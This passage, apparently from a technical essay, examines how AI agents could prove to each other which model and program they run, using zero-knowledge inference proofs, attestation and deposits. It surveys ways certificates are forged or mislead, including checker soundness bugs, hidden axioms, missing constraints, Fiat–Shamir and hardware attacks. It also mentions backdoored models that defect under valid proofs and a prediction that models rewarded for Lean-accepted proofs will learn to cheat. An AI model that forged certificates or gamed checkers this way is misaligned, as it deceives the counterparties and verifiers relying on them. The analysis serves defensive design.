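| | Sable, short text | Sable, long text | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick |
| **Parameters** | 32.5 billion | 32.5 billion | 400 billion |
| **Tokens** | 4,096 | 16,384 | 24 requests of 1,024 |
| **Proving time** | 92.5 seconds | 398 seconds | 223 seconds |
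| **Size of proof** | 135 megabytes | 346 megabytes | 19 megabytes per request |
| **Time to check on one core** | 19 seconds | 40 seconds | 21 seconds |

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports an overhead of 72 to 94 times compared with running the model in standard software. Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model in Solberg's own software, or about 90 times as long as in a standard system. At public prices, a proof for the shorter text costs 6.4 cents, which is negligible for a hotel booking but too much for a bid worth a fraction of a cent. The delay may matter more, since an agent that waits almost two minutes for each message can't negotiate quickly. To reduce the delay, the agent could generate a proof only for the message that commits it to a deal.

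Both systems require Bob to run a special version of his model. Ordinary language models use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can change with the software and the number of requests the machine processes at once. A proof needs a function with one definite result, so Sable and FlashProve use whole numbers. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated in the ordinary way matched FlashProve's version at every token. What Alice learned by testing the ordinary model may therefore not apply to the one Bob proves he ran.

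Alice also needs to know what each proof covers. By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, which could be enough for a move such as "cooperate" but not for the text of a contract. FlashProve also has an optional mode that checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. Sable covers the whole reply and proves that the model stopped where its rules require, so Bob can't cut off an inconvenient last sentence.

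The input matters as much as the weights, because Bob could commit to a well-known model and secretly instruct it to defect against Alice. Solberg's checker requires the complete input, including any instructions the server adds, and rejects a proof made with a hidden prefix. Alice would also have to read the instructions and decide whether to accept them.

Sable's proofs gradually reveal the model's weights, and anyone who collected about 19,000 proofs could reconstruct the model. Solberg therefore recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture.

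Even a perfect proof shows only that a committed model produced a certain output from a certain input, not that the model is cooperative. If the model has a backdoor that makes it defect, Bob can still truthfully prove that the defection came from the committed model. For a program with property F, the certificate supplies the missing evidence that the program is cooperative. No such certificate exists for a full language model, so the proof helps mainly if Alice or an evaluator has already tested the same version.

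Methods that need less computation give statistical evidence instead. *TOPLOC* (Ong et al., 2025) describes a fingerprint of a model's internal values that takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens. In the paper's tests, it produced no false alarms and missed no altered runs, but the verifier needs a copy of the model. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the producer commits to all the values in a run, then reveals those along one path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof about the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Checking one path can miss changes elsewhere in the network, so these methods suit routine monitoring better than a single high-stakes deal.

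### Deposits

Bob can also promise to pay if he runs the wrong program. Before the game, he places a deposit with a neutral party and signs the digest of his program. He later signs his move and the input his program received. If Alice disputes the move, a judge runs the program on that input. Bob forfeits the deposit if the result differs from the move he signed, or if he refuses to hand over the code.

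Substitution earns Bob 2 extra points, so a deposit above 2 deters him if Alice always catches him. If the deposit is 3 and goes to Alice, it also makes up for her loss, leaving Bob with 2 points and Alice with 3.

Deposits can also reduce the computing needed for succinct proofs. Suppose a proof takes 50 times as much computing as the run, and a neutral party demands proofs for a random 2% of Bob's moves after he has made them. On average, this doubles Bob's computing, whereas proving every move would multiply it by 51. But each substitution now has only a 2% chance of being caught, so the deposit has to exceed Bob's 2-point gain from defecting divided by 0.02, or 100 points. The deposit also has to grow with the number of deals it covers. If one deposit of 101 points covered 1,000 simultaneous deals, Bob could defect in all of them, gaining 2,000 points and losing only 101.

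The judge must be able to reproduce the run exactly. If Bob's agent uses an ordinary language model, a second run may give a different answer even if Bob was honest. The contract could require the whole-number version of the model, or let the judge examine only the gate, since the gate always gives the same output for the same inputs.

A deposit is also useful when Bob stays silent. If no valid move arrives by the deadline, he forfeits the deposit, and nobody has to examine his program. An honest Bob whose network fails would also lose it, so the deadline should leave him time to resend his move.

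Unlike the other remedies, a deposit leaves Bob free to defect and pay. He will defect if one of Alice's competitors offers him more than the deposit, or if the deal turns out to be worth more than the parties assumed. Money also can't repair some kinds of damage, such as a leaked passport.

### Versions, copies and actions outside the agent

The proof of F(B) never expires, because it is about a fixed text. But Bob may stop running that text, start several copies of it, or act without it. The statement that ties the certificate to his agent therefore has to be specific:

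```
Program:      digest of B's code, settings, fixed instructions and any model it relies on
Instance:     public key that this copy of B created when it started
Period:       1 to 7 March, or until this copy stops
Actions:      all payments from account 12, all messages signed with the instance's key
Certificate:  proof of F(B)
```

When Bob updates his agent, the digest changes, and Alice should refuse to rely on the old certificate. The end date prevents Bob from returning to an old version after someone discovers a flaw in its trusted base, such as a bug in its checker. A short period adds little work with attestation, because the program stays the same and Alice only has to request a new signature.

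A certificate covers each copy of an agent separately. If an agent provably spends at most 2,000 euros, ten copies can together spend 20,000. A limit on the total has to apply to something the copies share, such as the account.

Copies also let Bob choose among results. Suppose his agent cooperates 95% of the time. Bob can keep restarting it until it defects, which takes 20 attempts on average, and deliver only that result, even though every run followed the certified program. To prevent this, Alice can contribute to the random choice. In Sable, the random numbers depend on a number from the client, the committed weights and the prompt, so the server can't choose them. Bob could still pretend that the run failed and ask Alice for a new number. Solberg suggests that clients count such refusals.

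Finally, Bob can act without his agent. If he keeps a second key to account 12, he can empty the account while the agent cooperates. One of his employees could call Alice's customers, or another of his agents could cancel a delivery that the certified agent has promised. The list should therefore contain only actions that the certified agent alone controls, and Alice has no assurance about anything else.

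### Revealing information only to those who qualify

If Bob doesn't want to show Alice his code, he can give her its digest and a zero-knowledge proof that the program with that digest has property F, although F would then have to refer to programs by their digests. This works when Alice needs to know only one fact. But sometimes she needs the private information itself to agree on a deal, and revealing it would leave Bob open to exploitation.

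DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give the example of two countries that are close to war over a territory. Country 1 proposes a way to divide it, and if country 2 refuses, they fight. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong or weak. Country 2 could let inspectors in, but the inspectors would also find a weak point, which country 1 could then attack.

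As an illustration, suppose the territory is worth 1 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Country 2 wins with a probability of 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, so a strong country 2 accepts no less than 0.6 and a weak one no less than 0.2. If country 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is strong, it does best by offering 0.2, which gives it 0.68 on average, compared with 0.4 if it offers 0.6. But a strong country 2 refuses the lower offer, and the war leaves country 1 with 0.2 and country 2 with 0.6 on average. Both would prefer a peaceful split of 0.3 and 0.7.

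If a strong country 2 lets the inspectors in, country 1 will offer 0.6 and then attack the weak point. If the attack does 0.3 of damage, country 2 is left with 0.3, so it does better by keeping its secret and fighting.

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this with a commitment device that reveals its owner's information only to the right counterpart. Country 2's device admits inspectors only if country 1 has submitted a device that offers 0.7 to a strong rival, offers 0.2 to a weak one, and never attacks the weak point. The disclosure must be verifiable so that a weak country can't pass itself off as strong.

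They prove that such devices can support any achievable outcome in which each player gets at least as much as it could if the others punished it while keeping their information from it. In their basic construction, each device recognises the exact devices it expects, which makes it as brittle as the exact-copy program. They also describe a more flexible version, built on Oesterheld's simulation program, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by switching.

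Companies could use attestation to set a similar condition. Bob's enclave could release his code only to an enclave of Alice's that runs a checker with a certificate proving that it outputs only "accepted" or "rejected". Alice would learn whether Bob's agent has property F, but not how it sets prices. Unlike human inspectors, who would remember where the weak point is, the checker can erase the code when it has finished.

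## How certificates can be forged or mislead

Suppose Alice knows which program Bob is running, her checker has accepted its certificate for F(B), and her agent cooperates, but Bob's agent defects. Either F(B) is false and the checker accepted a bad proof, or F(B) is true but doesn't mean what Alice thought. A better checker helps only in the first case, because in the second every step of the proof can be correct.

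### Errors in the checker and its rules

One error in a checker can let someone forge any certificate. In standard logic a contradiction implies every statement, so someone who gets a contradiction past the checker can "prove" F(B) for a program that always defects. Reciprocator would then cooperate with that program. DUPOC searches for proofs itself, so it could find such a proof for any opponent and cooperate with everyone, even if nobody sends it a forgery.

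Special J, an early proof-carrying code system, had such an error. This compiler from the company Cedilla Systems turned Java programs into machine code with safety proofs. A Java object points to a table of its methods. To call a method on an object x, the compiled code finds the method in x's table and passes x to it. If the code passes a different object y instead, the method may treat a number stored in y as a memory address and write to that address. One of Special J's axioms allowed such a call to be proved safe. Christopher League, Zhong Shao and Valery Trifonov reported the flaw, which had gone undetected for more than three years, according to League's *A Type-Preserving Compiler Infrastructure* (2002).

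Today's checkers get more scrutiny, but researchers still find errors in them, now often with the help of AI. Lean's developers fixed two soundness bugs in its kernel within one week of July 2026. Patrick Hulin found one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), a forger could exploit that bug only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already cheat in simpler ways.

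The other bug was more serious. Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with the help of AI, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian quotes the developers' account. When the kernel processed certain data type definitions, it dropped some arguments before checking them, so an expression that breaks Lean's rules could be accepted and lead to a contradiction. Lean's front end, which people normally use to write proofs, catches such expressions, but a program can bypass it and send the definition straight to the kernel. The bug also got past comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

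An honest author is unlikely to trigger this bug by accident, so it casts little doubt on the cooperation theorems that researchers have checked in Lean. But Bob may have good reason to look for such bugs.

Rocq, formerly Coq, has had similar problems. It checks that types can be sorted into levels, which prevents a paradox in which a type contains itself. Users can switch this check off within one part of a file. OSV's vulnerability database entry *CVE-2026-72714* (2026) describes a bug that left the check off in the kernel afterwards, even though Rocq reported that it was back on. The bug made it possible to prove a contradiction without any axioms. Rocq's developers keep a public list of its critical bugs since version 8.0.

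### Foundational proof-carrying code

Special J's users had to trust the faulty rule because it was an axiom of the system. In *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, Appel (2001) proposes that consumers trust only general logic, arithmetic, the safety policy and a definition of what the processor does. The producer then has to prove every typing rule from that definition. Any attempt to prove Special J's faulty rule would have failed, which would have exposed the error.

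The definition treats the machine as a set of registers r and a memory m. It describes each instruction as a step from one state (r, m) to the next state (r', m'). An instruction that loads a memory cell into register i has to meet four conditions:

```
load(i, j, c):   r'(i) = m(r(j) + c)
                 readable(r(j) + c)
                 r'(x) = r(x) for every other register x
                 m' = m
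```

The line with "readable" is the safety policy. A real processor may load from any address, but in the model a load from a forbidden address has no next state. A program is safe if every state it can reach has a next state.

For the toy packet filter, readable(x) means p ≤ x ≤ p + 15. The filter's load from p + 8 meets all four conditions. The altered filter gets stuck loading from p + 40, so no proof can show that it is safe. The consumer reaches this conclusion without a verification-condition generator, which was the largest part of Special J's trusted base.

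In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) built such a system for the Sparc processor, the prototype mentioned earlier with under 2,700 trusted lines. By their count, Special J had 36,000 trusted lines, and other systems that run Java had 50,000 to 200,000. They cite a finding that early Java-enabled browsers averaged one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, Special J would have about twelve such bugs and the small system about one. The small system's true figure is probably lower, because a person can read all of its trusted code.

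Most of those lines define "safe" and aren't part of the checking program. The definition takes 1,865 lines, about 1,500 of which describe the processor. A mistake in it could lead to a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

The foundational approach also makes certificates harder to produce. Necula writes that this approach puts almost the entire burden of verification on the producer. He describes his own larger checker as somewhat less trustworthy, but it had already handled very large programs.

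### Using several checkers

A consumer can also run several checkers written by different people and accept a certificate only if it passes all of them. Lean hosts a public arena for independent kernels, including ones written in C++, Rust and Lean itself. If one kernel accepts a proof and another rejects it, at least one has a bug.

A forger can fool two checkers with one proof that exploits a different bug in each. The chance that both accept a forgery can therefore exceed the one in 10,000 expected if each had a 1% chance of accepting it and their errors were independent. The false Collatz disproof passed both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel in Rust. Nanoda checked the arguments that the official kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug made it accept the bad expression in them. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because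 its developers had copied that part of the design. Lean's developers conclude that independent checking still works, since the forgery needed two different bugs, but that users must keep both checkers up to date.

If every checker must agree, a bug that makes any one of them reject a valid certificate may lead two honest agents to defect against each other.

In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026), two people who work with formal methods, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether forgeries will soon fool experts. Max wins if, within a year, someone posts a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, and experienced Lean programmers who examine it need at least 48 hours to find the flaw. He expects AI companies to train models by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts, which he thinks will teach some models to cheat. Thomas also expects more soundness bugs, but he thinks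 people will catch forgeries quickly because they can inspect a proof in many ways. For example, writing out the false Collatz disproof's malformed definition as ordinary source code causes an error.

This is little help to an agent that must decide in milliseconds with no experts to consult, but the agent can copy a precaution that Thomas describes. Comparator exports the finished proof as plain data, so nothing in it can run as a program when the kernel reads it. An agent that accepts certificates only in this form avoids attacks that depend on running the forger's code next to the checker. According to the Lean project, some soundness bugs survive the export, so the agent should also use an independent checker.

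### Unproved axioms

If the checker lets producers add axioms, a forger can fake a proof without exploiting a bug. Appel and colleagues show that one line in their notation can declare a constant that counts as a proof of every formula. The consumer must therefore fix the axioms and the statement to be proved, and take only the proof from the producer.

An extra axiom can be easy to miss. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, presents a tiny, invalid proof of a theorem that took Andrew Wiles years to prove. Lean 4.33.1 marked it with the blue checkmarks that normally indicate a correct proof. Lean can establish a fact by running compiled code instead of having the kernel check it, but this adds an axiom that the compiler is trustworthy. The company had found an error in a Lean function that splits strings, and the invalid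 proof exploits that error, not a fault in the kernel. Anyone who asks Lean to list the theorem's axioms can see the extra one.

A consumer can prevent this by keeping a short list of permitted axioms and rejecting every proof that uses any others. Ciliberto and colleagues designed the Airlock to accept no unproved assumptions.

### Flaws in succinct proofs

A succinct proof may also certify a false claim if one of the equations that describe the computation is missing. Suppose a hotel room costs 500 euros with a discount and 600 without. The price is 600b + 500(1 − b), and the equation b(b − 1) = 0 forces b to be 0 (with the discount) or 1 (without it). If the programmer forgets this equation, a dishonest producer can set b to −5, which makes the price −3,000 + 3,000, or 0 euros. The proof is still valid because the remaining equations allow that price, even though the hotel doesn't offer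 it.

In 2019, the developers of Tornado Cash, a service that hides who sent a payment, found that a hash function in a library they used lacked a necessary constraint. Forgers could have faked proofs of deposits and withdrawn other people's money. The developers used the flaw themselves to move the funds to safety. When Stefanos Chaliasos and colleagues reviewed 141 flaws in succinct-proof systems in 2024, missing constraints accounted for nearly all the errors in the equations.

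Developers can search for missing constraints automatically, but the search tools can have bugs too. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* explains how a misplaced overflow check in a popular solver could invalidate the results of such a search.

Forgers can also exploit the random numbers used in the check. Producers usually calculate these from the digest of their commitment instead of getting them from the consumer, a method called the Fiat–Shamir transformation. It relies on the producer being unable to plan for the numbers before making the commitment. Researchers had known since 2003 that it could fail for protocols designed to break it. In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that it also fails for a popular protocol, GKR. A forger can write the program that the proof is about so that it calculates the digest and the resulting "random"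 number, then uses that number to make a false result pass the check.

The attack works whatever digest function the protocol uses. For any program and any output, an attacker can construct another program that behaves identically, along with an acceptable proof that the new program produces that output, even if it doesn't. This matters for agents because Bob writes his own program, and Alice would find nothing wrong by testing it. She is safer if she chooses the program herself, for example by accepting succinct proofs only about runs of a standard proof checker. Designers can also choose a digest function that requires more computation than the covered programs can perform.

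### Attacks on attestation hardware

Attestation depends on a secret key in the hardware. Someone who extracts this key can sign a statement that a machine is running Reciprocator when it is running something else. Researchers published several attacks on the main designs in 2025 and 2026:

| Attack | Target | Equipment | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Battering RAM (2025)** | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with older memory | About $50 | Get around the protection of memory |
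| **WireTap (2025)** | Intel SGX with older memory | Under $1,000 | Extract the attestation key |
| **TEE.fail (2025)** | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer memory | Under $1,000 | Extract attestation keys |
| **StackWarp (2026)** | AMD SEV-SNP | None | Interfere with a program inside a protected virtual machine |

The three attacks from 2025 use a small device placed between the processor and its memory. These processors encrypt what they store in memory, but the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, which leaks information. Intel and AMD don't claim to protect against attackers with physical access to the machine. This is a serious gap for Alice, because Bob owns the machine and can open it whenever he likes.

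Alice can insist that Bob's agent run in a data centre he can't enter, but then she has to trust the operator. Manufacturers can patch flaws such as StackWarp and revoke keys they know have leaked. Alice can also require a succinct proof for the message that commits Bob to a deal, so that a forger would have to defeat both the hardware and the cryptography.

### True statements that mislead

Bob can mislead Alice without exploiting any bug, by proving a weak property and giving it a familiar name. For example, he might advertise a "certified cooperator" when his theorem covers only opponents on a list. He can also hide the weakness in a definition. If a theorem concludes that B "cooperates", but an earlier definition says an agent cooperates unless it defects within the first second, the theorem allows B to defect after two seconds. Alice must therefore know every definition that the certified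 statement relies on, as Appel and colleagues point out. She can ignore definitions that appear only inside the proof, because the checker verifies their use.

A theorem can also depend on a condition that is never met. A program has property F with length limit L if it cooperates with every opponent that has a valid certificate of at most L characters. If Bob sets L to 10, no valid certificate fits, because a certificate has to contain the sentence it proves, which is longer than ten characters. A program that always defects therefore has property F for L = 10, and Bob can prove this in a few lines. Alice is safe if her checker writes out F with her own value of L. She should also confirm that her limit allows at least one valid certificate, such as Reciprocator's.

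Contradictory assumptions have the same effect. If a packet-filter policy stated that register r0 holds both p and p + 1 at the start, every filter would count as safe, because no machine could start in that state. *Models for Security Policies in Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel and Felten, 2001) describes how to ensure that a policy is consistent and how to reason about whether the host implements its side of the policy.

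A proof can also mislead when its model leaves out a channel through which harm can occur. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that let one program infer another's secrets from small differences in timing. Coopersmith (2026), in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, notes that formal proofs gave no protection because processors behaved differently from the models. Appel's model, for instance, includes registers and memory but not timing. Similarly, Bob's agent could be proven never to send Alice's prices to anyone, yet reveal them through how quickly it answers messages. Alice has to check which channels the model covers, then either close the others or accept the risk.

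Finally, the text on the screen may differ from the formula that the checker receives. Lean lets authors redefine its notation, so a file can display one theorem and give the kernel another. Even without new notation, a Cyrillic letter can make two different names look the same. The wager recommends treating new definitions with the same suspicion as new axioms. An automated consumer can avoid relying on the display by writing the statement itself, as DUPOC and the Airlock do. Comparator similarly compares the exported proof with a trusted copy of the statement.

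### Bugs in verified systems

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for such failures in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They read and tested the code of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that coordinate several machines. The developers of each system had proved important properties of it. Fonseca's team found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in unverified code that connects the verified part to its surroundings, such as the network and the disk. Three were in specifications and two in verification tools.

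One bug in the unverified code let a client slip extra commands into a request. One specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. The program did so anyway, but its proof would have passed even if it had not. One of the tools could report success after the prover had crashed.

The team found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves, which is evidence that the proofs worked. For an agent such as Reciprocator, the study suggests testing the code that receives certificates and the code that turns "cooperate" into a payment. Alice can also test a specification by deliberately breaking the program, because if the proof still passes, the specification is missing something.

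### What a forger can gain

Some false certificates may get through despite these defences, so Alice needs to know how many she can tolerate. Suppose a share f of the certificates her checker accepts are false, and their holders defect. If she cooperates with everyone whose certificate passes, she gets 3 from each honest holder and 0 from each of the others. Without certificates, both sides defect and she gets 1.

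```
relying on certificates:    3(1 − f) + 0f = 3(1 − f)
mutual defection:           1

Relying on them is better when   3(1 − f) > 1,   so when   f < 2/3
```

Alice can therefore come out ahead even if more than half the certificates are false. But this depends on the standard payoffs and on her having no better alternative than mutual defection.

| Situation | Alice's payoff without certificates | Her payoff when betrayed | Largest share of false certificates she can tolerate |
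|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard payoffs** | 1 | 0 | 66.7% |
| **Contracts and reputation already secure cooperation in 90% of encounters** | 2.8 | 0 | 6.7% |
| **A betrayal does lasting damage** | 1 | −100 | 1.9% |

The share may also change suddenly. If many consumers use the same checker, one bug exposes all of them at once.

A forger gets 5 points by defecting on Alice, 2 more than an honest agent gets. Suppose each point is worth a dollar. If a forgery costs K dollars and works for n encounters before someone exposes it, the forger profits when 2n is greater than K. Equipment for attacking attestation that costs $1,000 pays for itself after 500 encounters. If an AI model finds a checker bug for $20, the forger is in profit after 11 encounters.

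The forger's first defection can expose it, because a program with property F never defects against a valid certificate. The victim should therefore publish the forged certificate and a record of the encounter. A forger with 100 encounters an hour gains 4,800 points if the warning takes a day to spread, but only 200 if it takes an hour. Consumers can also limit how many deals a new agent may have open at once.

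Consumers have to stop using the flawed checker or hardware until someone fixes it, since banning the agent doesn't stop its owner from returning under another name with the same forgery. Agents that lose their only checker will have to defect in the meantime, which is another reason to have a second one ready.

### Agreements that harm outsiders

Even a sound certificate that both parties understand correctly can support cooperation that harms someone else. Suppose two shops are the only sellers of a product, and "cooperate" means charging 15 euros instead of 10. Both shops earn more, and every customer pays 5 euros extra. Price-fixing agreements between people often collapse because each member suspects the others of secretly cutting prices. Certified agents could remove that suspicion, which would leave customers less protected. The checker can't prevent this, because it tests only whether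 the proof is valid. Competition authorities would have to prohibit such agreements, and the certified statements could give them exact evidence of what the sellers had agreed.
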